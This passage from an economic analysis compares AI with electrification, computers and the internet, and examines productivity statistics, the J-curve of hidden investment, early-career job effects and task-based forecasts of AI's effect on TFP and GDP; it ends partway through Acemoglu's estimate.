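to the growth of output. Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated that between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware earned 0.9 percent of income and grew by 17 percent a year, while software earned 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent. Together they added about 0.26 percentage points a year. David accepts the arithmetic but thinks it leaves the collapse of TFP growth unexplained.

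Users also got less out of computers than the falling price of computing power implies, because new software used up much of the extra speed. Sichel estimated that the price of computer services, which combine hardware and software, fell 7.9 percent a year. Support, training and time lost to problems could bring a business's cost of owning a personal computer to ten times the purchase price. If so, a free computer would have cut that cost by only a tenth. Similarly, an AI contract review still includes the cost of the lawyer's hours of checking, even if the AI is free.

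Firms mostly used computers to do old work slightly better. In the 1970s some offices bought dedicated word processors for repetitive documents such as insurance forms. Personal computers displaced these machines in the mid-1980s because they were more flexible, and they also let offices produce typeset documents and presentation graphics. David thinks personal computers did little to change how groups of people organised their work. Many were used largely as simple terminals for the company's mainframe, which David and Wright compare to the electric motors that manufacturers added to their old shafts.

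Output per hour in American business rose by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, and by about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004.

Stephen Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting to estimate how much of the improvement was due to computers. The method counts the gains from using computers, found by applying the formula above to computer capital per hour worked, and the TFP gains of the industry that makes them. If a factory makes computers twice as powerful with the same staff, its measured output doubles, even if the buyers do nothing useful with them. An industry that makes up 1.5 percent of the economy and raises its TFP by 17 percent a year adds about a quarter of a percentage point to annual national growth in this way.

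In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Oliner and Sichel examined why output per hour grew about one percentage point a year faster in 1996–99 than in 1991–95. They attributed nearly half a point of the increase to the use of computers, software and communications equipment, and about a quarter of a point to the making of computers and the chips inside them. Most of the rest came from faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP) elsewhere in the economy.

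The half-point estimate for computer use is based on the assumption that computers earned their owners a normal return. Computers that a firm bought but never used would still have added to the estimate, and the waste would have appeared as lower TFP growth in the rest of the economy. Because TFP growth there rose, large-scale waste is unlikely. In later work with Kevin Stiroh, Oliner and Sichel found that computers mattered less after 2000, when firms under pressure on profits restructured and cut costs.

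The computer case fits David's argument fairly well, since the productivity gain came after a long wait and after many firms had reorganised. But it differs from electrification in two ways that matter for AI. A good part of the speed-up came from producing the technology, whereas the surge of the 1920s came from the factories that used it. The speed-up was also short. After 2004, growth in output per hour fell back to about 1.5 percent a year for more than a decade, although computers kept getting cheaper and more common.

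### The internet

In the internet's first years, its capability curve mostly reflected connection speed. A typical home modem carried 14.4 kilobits a second in the early 1990s and 56 by 1998, which cut the time to download a three-megabyte song from 28 minutes to about seven. The Census Bureau's household surveys give the adoption curve and show why it was so steep.

| Year | Homes with a computer | Homes with internet access | Online share of homes with a computer |
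|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8% | – | – |
| 1993 | 23% | – | – |
| 1997 | 37% | 18% | 49% |
| 2000 | 51% | 42% | 81% |
| 2001 | 56% | 50% | 90% |
| 2003 | 62% | 55% | 89% |

Computers took 16 years to go from 8 to 51 percent of homes, while the internet took four to go from 18 to 50 percent. The internet spread faster because nearly every home already had a telephone line, and a family that also had a computer needed only a modem and a subscription of about $20 a month. By 2001 nine in ten homes with a computer were online, so the internet could spread only about as fast as computers did until mobile phones gave people another way to get online.

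People then took much longer to move their spending online than to get connected. In 2001 half of homes had internet access, but online sales made up only about 1 percent of American retail sales. The share reached about 4 percent in 2010 and 16 percent in 2024. Shops and parcel companies had to build warehouses, payment systems and delivery routes, and shoppers had to get used to buying things they hadn't seen.

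The slowdown after 2004 has encouraged the view that digital technology is weaker than its predecessors. Nokia's *Digital networks at the nexus of productivity growth* (2019) summarises the economic historian Robert Gordon's argument that digital technology won't raise productivity as much as a handful of great inventions, including electricity and the combustion engine, did in the last century. The paper responds that those inventions raised productivity once networks had carried their effects across the economy, and that digital networks could do the same. Nokia sells network equipment, so it has an interest in this argument. Gordon's view is a reason not to assume that a disappointing result is only a delay, because a delay and a weak technology look the same until the gain arrives.

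### What carries over to AI

AI at work today looks a lot like the electric motors that turned factories' old shafts. Most firms that use AI have changed nothing about their business to do so. When a company's staff draft emails with a chatbot, the saving matters about as much as the coal a factory saved by installing a motor. If the large gains need redesigned work, an adoption curve that counts users will rise before the gains appear, as the curve for motors did.

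A firm's existing record systems, software and procedures that still work are the equivalent of old plant. An insurer that keeps its claims system is making the same calculation as the manufacturer who kept the $80 steam plant. A steam engine eventually needed replacing, which forced a decision. The insurer may keep its system for longer, because data and routines don't wear out and old software can run for decades. David points out that the stock of old mainframe programs kept growing after the 1960s while firms left it unadapted to faster machines.

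One argument against the parallel is that AI, like the internet, reaches people through devices they already have. Online shopping suggests that this advantage affects how many people use a technology much more than how heavily they use it.

AI is also sold by subscription or by the token, so a firm can try it without a large purchase. Electricity was a pay-as-you-go service as well. Motors' share of factory power doubled in the decade when factories switched from generating power to buying it, and with cheap current small workshops could run machines they could never have run on steam. But a factory that needed a new building still had to pay for it. Pay-as-you-go pricing lowers the cost of trying a technology but not the cost of reorganising around it.

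Another objection came from the economist Jack Triplett, who argued that computers had become cheaper so much faster than electricity that electricity's timetable did not apply to them. David answered with Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services fell 7.9 percent a year, close to the 7.0 percent for electric power between 1899 and 1948. Triplett thought that estimate too low. His objection is far stronger for AI, since a 13-fold fall in price each year is a fall of 92 percent, while the price of electric power never fell more than about 10 percent a year for any length of time. David's answer still partly holds, because users also pay for the work needed to put the machine to use, and the price of that work falls slowly.

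David calculated that the share of factory power supplied by motors on the factory floor grew 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, and that computers' share of equipment services grew 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. He offered no timetable, and warned that such matches are probably coincidences and that the history doesn't show that a productivity surge must come. Counting years doesn't give a firm date for one either. Productivity growth in American factories picked up in 1919, 37 years after the Pearl Street power station opened. The computer upturn of 1995 came 24 years after the first commercial microprocessor and 14 years after IBM's first personal computer. Adding these intervals to November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, gives 2059, 2046 and 2036.

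The difference with the least precedent is that AI can do some of the work of installing itself. A motor couldn't draw up a new floor plan, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, move the data and draft the new procedures. How much this helps depends on how much of the redesign is technical work. In the earlier example, a firm would spend $200,000 on a redesign to save $60,000 a year. If $120,000 of that were for software and data work, and $80,000 for training, negotiation and settling who answers for mistakes, then cutting the technical part by nine-tenths would reduce the total to $92,000. The firm would recover its money in about 18 months instead of 40, and $80,000 of the remaining cost would be for work that people have to do with each other.

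## Why statistics on output and jobs can trail adoption

A firm can use AI heavily for years before any gain shows up in official statistics. This delay is separate from the adoption lag because it begins only once people are using the technology. Part of it arises inside firms, where work finished sooner at one step often has to wait for the next. Another part comes from accounting. When a firm spends $80,000 of staff time on training and new procedures, statisticians record the wages as a cost but don't record the improved way of working as an asset.

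### From faster tasks to more output

In a report for the IT firm Bytes, The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, traced how gains from AI shrink between individual tasks and the company as a whole. Its *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* reports that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolve 14 percent more queries an hour, and professionals finish writing and analysis tasks 40 percent faster. Software developers with AI tools produce more than three times as much code but release only 30 percent more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it.

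A simple model shows how both software figures can be true. If writing code takes a share w of the time needed to release a piece of software, tripling the speed of writing cuts the total time to

1 − w + w / 3

of what it was. Releasing 30 percent more software in the same time means the total has fallen to 1/1.3, or 77 percent, which makes w about 35 percent. If the code then wrote itself instantly, releases would rise by only about 53 percent. The remaining time goes on checking, testing and launching, and the firm gains more only by speeding those up too.

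Managers describe the same problem in other kinds of work. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), the workplace adviser Brian Elliott says that almost every company has seen individuals report gains that don't appear in the company's results. An executive at a dinner Peck attended had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved.

### The productivity J-curve

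Part of the delay comes from accounting and would exist even if firms wasted none of the time they saved. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) observe that a general-purpose technology requires large complementary investments, many of which do not appear on balance sheets. If a firm's staff build a machine, statisticians count it as output and add it to the capital stock. If the same staff spend a year redesigning how the firm handles orders, they also create something that lasts, but statisticians count only the hours they worked.

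Measured total factor productivity (TFP) therefore looks too low in the early years, because part of the output is not counted. Later, the redesigned process raises the firm's output without any increase in the inputs that statisticians measure, so TFP growth looks too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

In the model, the error in a given year is

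measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = sK × gK − sI × gI

where sI is hidden investment as a share of output and gI its growth rate, while sK is the share of output that comes from hidden assets and gK the growth rate of the stock of those assets. The error depends on growth. A firm that spends the same amount on training every year has a gI of zero, so its training doesn't drag down measured growth, however much it spends.

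Consider a firm of 100 employees who produce $10 million a year. In year 1 it adopts an AI tool that makes everyone 4 percent more productive, so they could produce $10.4 million. The firm also moves some employees to redesigning its work, which reduces output by $1 million in each of the first two years and $0.5 million in the third. Each dollar of output given up for redesign adds 20 cents a year to output from the following year on.

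| Year | Staff time spent on redesign | Output gained from earlier redesign | Recorded output | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | $10.0m | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $1.0m | – | $9.4m | 94 | 104 |
| 2 | $1.0m | $0.2m | $9.6m | 96 | 104 |
| 3 | $0.5m | $0.4m | $10.3m | 103 | 104 |
| 4 | – | $0.5m | $10.9m | 109 | 104 |
| 5 | – | $0.5m | $10.9m | 109 | 104 |

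True productivity here counts the redesign as output and excludes the return on it. In year 1, true productivity rises by 4 percent but measured productivity falls by 6 percent, because hidden investment goes from nothing to 10 percent of the previous year's output. From year 1 to year 5, measured productivity rises by 16 percent although true productivity doesn't change. The firm produces an extra $0.5 million a year by then, but this is the return on $2.5 million of staff time, like the return on a new machine. Statisticians who can't see the investment will attribute the return to efficiency.

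Firms also start adopting AI in different years. If three such firms start a year apart, their average measured productivity falls to about 97 in year 2 and doesn't pass 100 until year 4, when the earliest firm is already at 109. The dip in national figures should therefore be shallower and longer than in any single firm.

### How much investment stays hidden

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate the size of hidden assets from share prices. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may be what they think its processes and skills are worth. Across US listed companies, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with about two to three dollars of market value. But research spending has grown steadily for decades, so it causes almost no error in measured productivity growth.

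Software is different because spending on it has grown fast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no comparable company data on software and hardware, so they assumed that each dollar spent corresponded to $10 of market value, close to an earlier estimate of about $12 with a standard error of $4. In their revised figures, true TFP was 11.3 percent above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017.

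If these estimates are right, official statistics have missed a great deal of investment. But the gap was still widening in 2017, and the upswing had not arrived more than two decades after the software dip began. The correction also doesn't explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 version of the calculation, the slowdown was 1.68 percentage points a year with the correction and 1.23 without it, because firms had also been making large hidden investments before 2004. The method also assumes that investors value companies correctly. If they overvalue technology companies, the hidden assets will look larger than they are.

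### The dip in American factories

Firm-level data provide a more direct test. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys, done with the Census Bureau, that asked manufacturers about AI in 2017 and 2021. This AI predated generative tools and did jobs such as inspecting products with cameras or scheduling maintenance. About 23 percent of plants used some form of it in 2021.

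Plants that used more AI produced more. But after the researchers allowed for each plant's size, industry, management, equipment and other digital technology, a plant whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower TFP.

The researchers also tried to isolate cause and effect by comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. They argue that this lack of expertise affects how much AI a plant uses but not how well it otherwise runs. They estimate a TFP loss of about 44 percent, but only for plants whose use of AI depended on having that expertise. A loss that large is hard to take at face value because plants with AI experts may well differ in ways the data don't capture, so the evidence that there was a loss is stronger than the evidence for its size.

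The plants' other records suggest what went wrong. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked, such as routinely reviewing production targets.

Some adopters later did well. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment over four years, while the sector's employment shrank by 1.5 percent. These gains are for firms that survived, and the data don't show when each one adopted AI, so the length of the dip is unknown.

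McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to real adjustment costs. In the accounting version of the J-curve, the dip would disappear if statisticians could count redesign as output. But a factory that makes fewer goods while it learns a new system has permanently lost that output. The two kinds of dip look the same in the productivity figures, and both delay the gains from adoption.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to generative AI. A chatbot that drafts emails doesn't interrupt a production line, so a firm that uses AI only in this way should have little or no dip. The firm also has no investment that would later produce an upswing.

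### What would count against the J-curve

The J-curve can explain both weak productivity figures, because firms may still be investing, and strong ones, because the returns may have started to arrive. A technology that never pays off would produce the same weak figures as one in the early part of the curve. In a note reported by Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI might have a J-curve effect, but also that it might not.

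To be useful, the argument needs evidence that the hidden investment exists. Hiding one percentage point of productivity growth in a year takes a rise in hidden investment worth 1 percent of output, or very roughly 1 percent of all working hours. In the Census Bureau's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, firms using AI employed 32 percent of workers, and 64 percent of those firms had changed nothing about their business to use it. Tabarrok reports that weighting the answers by employment makes little difference. Firms that had changed anything at all therefore employed about

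0.32 × 0.36 ≈ 0.12

or 12 percent of workers. To hide a full point of growth, those firms would have had to move nearly 9 percent of their staff time into redesign within one year, about three and a half hours a week for every employee. Hiding another point the next year would take a further increase of the same size. A few firms may be doing this, but an average that high is implausible when many of the changes were no more than training some existing staff.

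Up to early 2026, investment by AI users that the statistics miss could probably have hidden at most a few tenths of a percentage point of growth a year. The small scale of this investment also limits any later upswing, because firms can't earn returns on redesign they haven't done.

Share prices offer another check. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson write that a technology whose adopters don't build up sizeable hidden assets shouldn't count as general-purpose. If AI is general-purpose, investors should therefore value firms that reorganise around it above otherwise similar firms. Slok looked instead at revenue per worker and profit margins, and Peck reports that he found both have been flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Profits would also be flat in the early years of a J-curve, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

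The clearest test of the J-curve is whether gains appear over time. McElheran and colleagues found gains within about four years among younger plants. If firms that redesigned their work around generative AI in 2024 and 2025 haven't pulled ahead of comparable firms by about 2029, the J-curve will be a poor explanation for AI's missing results. A forecaster who relies on it should state in advance when the upswing will come and how large it will be.

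### US productivity in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics's quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that American labour productivity (output per hour) outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output grew at the same rate, and hours worked didn't change. Productivity growth from a year earlier, which is a less erratic measure, was 2.4 percent.

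| Period | Growth in output per hour, nonfarm business (per year) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster in this business cycle than in the last one, but AI probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude that the pickup mostly reflects factors that came before generative AI spread. The timing supports this conclusion. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Hardly any firms can have been using generative AI productively by then. Using data through the third quarter of 2025, Batten puts growth since the beginning of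 2023 at 2.7 percent a year. Growth over the latest four quarters was no faster, although use of AI at work had risen a good deal.

The industry figures are mixed. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while in nonfinancial corporations it rose by 5.0 percent. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that output per hour in the information sector has risen unusually fast since generative AI arrived and far outpaced the rest of the economy. An early effect should appear in this sector because it uses AI heavily. But it also includes software companies that sell AI, so a rise in its output per hour mixes the gains from using AI with the boom in producing it.

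Building AI affects the national figures in a similar way. Investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributes almost all of that growth to AI. Investment was one of the two biggest contributors to economic growth. Baker ties the other, consumer spending, to gains in share prices. The investment reflects companies building AI more than using it.

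Revisions add to the uncertainty. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the BLS's first estimate, published in November. A month later the BLS raised that estimate by 1.3 percentage points and year-over-year growth from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. Larger revisions can come later. In early 2026 the BLS cut its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. Its output estimates did not change, so measured productivity growth over the business cycle rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

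Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries, and nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firms' productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, while those in the United States expected 2.25 percent.

The American forecast averages about 0.75 points a year over three years, nearly as much as the whole rise in productivity growth since the last business cycle. An effect that large would matter for the economy, but separating it from other causes of a change in growth would take several years of data.

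### Brynjolfsson's upswing and Frey's doubts

Brynjolfsson thinks the US has begun to move from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". In a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, he estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade, according to The Decoder. His main evidence, quoted in Carrigan's (2026) *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*, is that revised data lowered the estimate of payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs while output remained strong, growing 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter.

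The 2.7 percent figure depends on how one measures annual growth. The BLS's first figures for the fourth quarter, reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, show productivity growth of 2.8 percent between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, but 2.2 percent between the averages of the two years. They also show productivity growing at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the fourth quarter. By May the estimate of that annual rate was 1.8 percent.

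The economist Carl Benedikt Frey used that lower figure to argue the opposite in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. When demand is strong, for example, a restaurant serves more customers with the same staff, so its output per hour rises even though its methods haven't improved. After this correction, Frey writes, productivity grew by just 0.2 percent over the year.

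The 0.2 percent figure may overstate the contrast with the official 2.8 percent. Frey calls it labour productivity, but the San Francisco data he links to are on TFP. If 0.2 percent is a TFP figure, part of the difference comes from additional equipment, which would contribute a lot during a data-centre boom. The correction also relies on estimating how hard firms are working, which nobody observes directly. Even so, growth that almost disappears after the correction is weak evidence of gains from reorganised work, which should raise TFP.

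Frey's explanation is a "verification tax" rather than a delay. He argues that someone with expertise has to check any AI output for which a person is accountable. His example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion containing citations that AI had made up, and opposing lawyers found the errors before the firm did. In his view, AI saves time where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as in routine customer support, and much less elsewhere.

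The two accounts lead to different forecasts. If the obstacle is unfinished redesign, productivity should improve as firms complete it, even with today's models. If the obstacle is checking AI output, gains should depend on better ways of checking or on models reliable enough to need less of it. On this point Frey cites METR's finding that developers were 19 percent slower with AI, but that evidence is ageing because it comes from the tools of early 2025.

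*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* recalls Brynjolfsson's bet that productivity growth would average 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s. He looks likely to win. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, so growth of only about 0.8 percent a year until the end of 2029 would bring the average to 1.8 percent. But much of the growth he needs happened before firms adopted generative AI, so winning would be weak evidence for the J-curve.

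The productivity data fit a small AI effect that is now growing, and also no effect outside the technology industry. They don't yet fit a large, economy-wide gain from firms reorganising around AI. A better sign of an upswing would be faster demand-adjusted TFP growth in industries that use AI but don't make it, led by firms that changed their work earlier.

### Jobs

AI's effect on employment is even less visible than its effect on output. When the Census Bureau asked firms in late 2025 and early 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 95.7 percent reported no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease, according to Tabarrok. Two years earlier, 94.6 percent had reported no change. Information was the only sector in which fewer than 92 percent reported no change.

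The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect a 0.7 percent cut in employment, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. US employees who answered the same question expected a 0.5 percent rise. Neither group has a track record of predicting this kind of change. Answers about individual firms also can't simply be summed to get a national total, since a firm that grows because of AI may hire people whom a competitor lets go.

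Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on either and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent, though many of the workers said AI saved them time. The study is good evidence that widespread use can leave pay and hours unchanged for a while, but it covers only the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

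Averages can hide losses among people who are trying to enter a profession. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work at the same firms. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them.

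How much of the fall is due to AI is still disputed, because higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom hit some of the same jobs at about the same time. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but they expect most of the transition to come later.

A fall in hiring of this kind would barely show up in the Census answers. Suppose a firm of 200 people normally hires eight graduates a year but hires only five because AI now does some of their work. Over the year, its total employment ends up about 1.5 percent lower than it would have been, and the manager who fills in the survey may well answer that AI had no effect. The graduates it didn't hire don't appear in any survey of the firm's staff.

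## Combining capability and adoption in one forecast

Economists usually combine the two curves into a forecast of output by multiplying a few fractions: how much of the economy's work AI can affect, how much of that work people do with it, and how much each use saves. The results range from a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years to a GDP almost a third higher by 2030. Some of that spread reflects different views of AI, and the rest depends on whether each forecaster models adoption as a curve, treats it as a fixed fraction or leaves it out.

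### Multiplying m, d and a

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives capability and adoption separate curves. It describes three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The paper was published in September by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. Anthropic sells Claude and stands to gain if customers and investors expect AI to transform the economy, and some of the paper's data come from Claude.

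One of its examples of a task is reviewing a contract, and each single review is an "instance" of that task. AI raises TFP by roughly

sL × m × d × a

where sL is labour's share of income (60 percent), m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by wages, and d is the share of the instances of those tasks that people do with AI. The last factor, a, is the gain per use written as a logarithm. An a of 0.30 means that the cost of an instance falls by 26 percent, 0.45 means 36 percent and 0.80 means 55 percent.

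The factors multiply, as one dollar of GDP shows. In the paper's middle scenario for 2030, "substantial change", 60 cents of the dollar pay for labour. AI affects 30 percent of that work, or 18 cents. People use it on 40 percent of the instances of that work, which leaves 7.2 cents. A gain of 0.45 on 7.2 cents is 3.2 cents, so TFP rises by about 3.2 percent. Solving the model exactly gives 2.9 percent.

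Korinek and colleagues model m and d as separate logistic curves. The ceiling for m is 62.4 percent, the share of workers in cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work, and the ceiling for d is 100 percent. The gain per use follows a straight line.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m, tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
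| d, instances done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| a, gain per use (log) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP gain from the formula | 0.25% to 0.38% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| TFP gain in the full model | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain in the full model | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

The gains in the table are relative to an economy without AI. The full model also includes a small boost from faster research. At the starting values, with a at 0.30, the formula gives

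0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025

or a quarter of a percent, which nobody could pick out of the productivity statistics.

Setting d to 1 assumes that people use AI on every instance it could affect. In the substantial scenario, TFP would then rise by 8.1 percent instead of 3.2, so incomplete adoption would leave about 60 percent of the potential gain from 2030's AI unrealized.

### Why GDP rises more than TFP

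In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3 percent and TFP by only 3.1 percent. Most of the difference comes from extra capital, which TFP leaves out. A richer economy invests more, and automation shifts work from people to machines, which have to be built. By 2030 the capital stock in this scenario is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so the extra capital adds roughly 5.5 points to GDP. Adding the TFP gain brings the total to 8.6 points, and higher unemployment subtracts about half a point.

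The GDP figure therefore depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns. They concede that five years of saving at historical rates would not supply that much capital, but argue that much of it is computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and which takes only a year or two to build. If the response were 1 percent instead of 3, the GDP gain would be 6.4 percent in the substantial scenario and 21 percent in the extreme one. If capital were available without limit at today's return, the gains would be 10 and 43 percent.

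Two forecasters can agree on the capability and adoption curves and still disagree about GDP because of factors unrelated to either curve. Total factor productivity (TFP) is therefore a better figure than GDP for comparing forecasts.

### Mixing the scenarios

Korinek and colleagues raise capability, adoption and the gain per use together from one scenario to the next. Combining the capability of one scenario with the adoption of another gives six more forecasts. In this table, m and a count as capability, and the published scenarios lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

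| Capability in 2030 | d = 20% | d = 40% | d = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (m 20%, a 0.30) | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Substantial (m 30%, a 0.45) | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Extreme (m 50%, a 0.80) | 4.8% | 9.6% | 14.4% |

Very capable AI that few people use raises TFP by 4.8 percent, more than in the substantial scenario, while weak AI that most people use raises it by 2.2 percent. Capability makes the larger difference here only because it varies more across the scenarios. From modest to extreme, capability (m × a) rises nearly sevenfold and adoption (d) rises threefold.

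The off-diagonal corners of the table are probably less likely than the diagonal, since better AI gives people more reason to use it. But the model doesn't connect the two curves, so doubling a would leave the path of d unchanged. A forecaster who thinks falling costs drive adoption should raise d along with a, while one who thinks firms wait for better versions might lower d for a few years.

Output data alone can't identify m and d separately because they enter the model only as a product. TFP rises by the same amount whether AI affects 60 percent of tasks and people use it on 20 percent of the instances of those tasks, or it affects 30 percent and people use it on 40 percent. Separating the two takes independent evidence on each, and the starting value for m is a weak point.

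### A capability measure made from use

The 14 percent for m is observed exposure, which counts a task only if Anthropic has recorded enough work-related use of Claude for it. Ninety-seven percent of recorded use is for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible for a language model. In effect, observed exposure is a feasibility rating with the little-used tasks removed. It rises when people find new uses for Claude, even if Claude hasn't improved.

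This would do no harm if d measured how often people use AI within the tasks that pass the test, because the product would then be the share of all work done with AI, however it was divided between m and d. But Korinek and colleagues start d from the Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms that use AI. They lower it to 10 percent because, they argue, firms use AI on few tasks and on only some instances of each. The first reason is already reflected in m, which leaves out tasks with little or no AI use. The forecast therefore counts low adoption twice, and its starting point is too low.

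The half weight for assisted tasks has an effect in the same direction, because the formula assigns the same savings to a task done with AI's help as to a task AI does alone. If all the recorded use were assistance, m would be 28 percent without the halving.

Korinek and colleagues take their 2030 values for m from the range of the feasibility ratings, with 20 percent near the low end, 30 in the middle and 50 near the top. Those figures can also serve as starting values:

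| Starting value for m | m × d, with d at 10% | TFP gain, with a at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (observed exposure) | 1.4% | 0.25% |
| 20% (low feasibility) | 2.0% | 0.36% |
| 30% (middle) | 3.0% | 0.54% |
| 50% (high) | 5.0% | 0.90% |

Even the highest figure is under 1 percent, so the choice of measure matters little for 2026, but it matters much more for what has to happen by 2030. In the substantial scenario, the share of the economy's work done with AI rises from 1.4 to 12 percent because m roughly doubles and d quadruples. But m is based on recorded use at the start and on rated feasibility at the end, so part of its rise comes from the change in measure. With the middle feasibility rating at both dates, m would stay at 30 percent and the whole increase in the share of work done with AI would come from adoption. Because the ratings date from 2023, the scenario would then need AI to be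 usable for no more tasks in 2030 than the raters thought possible with 2023 models.

### Checking the product against hours worked

Survey data on working hours avoid the problem because they measure m × d directly. In the August results of Harvard's adoption tracker, AI use took 5.3 percent of work hours and saved 2.1 percent, so the same work would have taken 7.4 percent of hours without AI. That is more than five times the model's starting value of m × d, and the substantial scenario doesn't reach 7.4 percent until about the beginning of 2029.

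The same answers imply an a of ln(7.4 / 5.3), or 0.33, well within the range that Korinek and colleagues start from. The TFP gain would be

0.6 × 0.074 × 0.33 ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percent. This is probably too high. Someone who reports an hour with a chatbot may have used it for ten minutes of that hour, METR's developers showed how badly people judge the time they save, and saved time doesn't always become output. Spread over the period since ChatGPT's release, 1.5 percent is about 0.4 points a year, which the productivity figures can neither confirm nor exclude.

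The outlook still depends on how the 7.4 percent divides between m and d. If AI can affect only 14 percent of work, people already use it on more than half of that work, and further growth has to come mainly from better AI. If AI can affect 50 percent, people use it on only about a seventh of that work, and output could grow a good deal with existing models.

Even when people are asked about capability separately from adoption, the forecast depends on how the question is put. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about eight tasks, ranging from routine business emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it that way. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight by 2030, which the researchers convert to an m of 44 percent. The survey also asked employed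 people what share of their own working hours would go to tasks AI could do about as well as they could. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27 percent, which makes m about 17 percent. With the respondents' median answers for d and a (0.40 and 0.44), the TFP gain by 2030 is 4.6 percent using the first value of m and 1.8 percent using the second. People may underestimate how much of their own work AI could do, or they may judge it more accurately because they know it better than they know tax returns and software.

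### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses the same kind of multiplication and reaches a much smaller number. About 20 percent of work is exposed to AI, and 23 percent of that is worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent. On this work AI saves 27 percent of labour costs, the average of the 14 and 40 percent gains in trials with customer-support staff and professional writers. Labour is a little over half of the cost of doing these tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 15 percent. The result is

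0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

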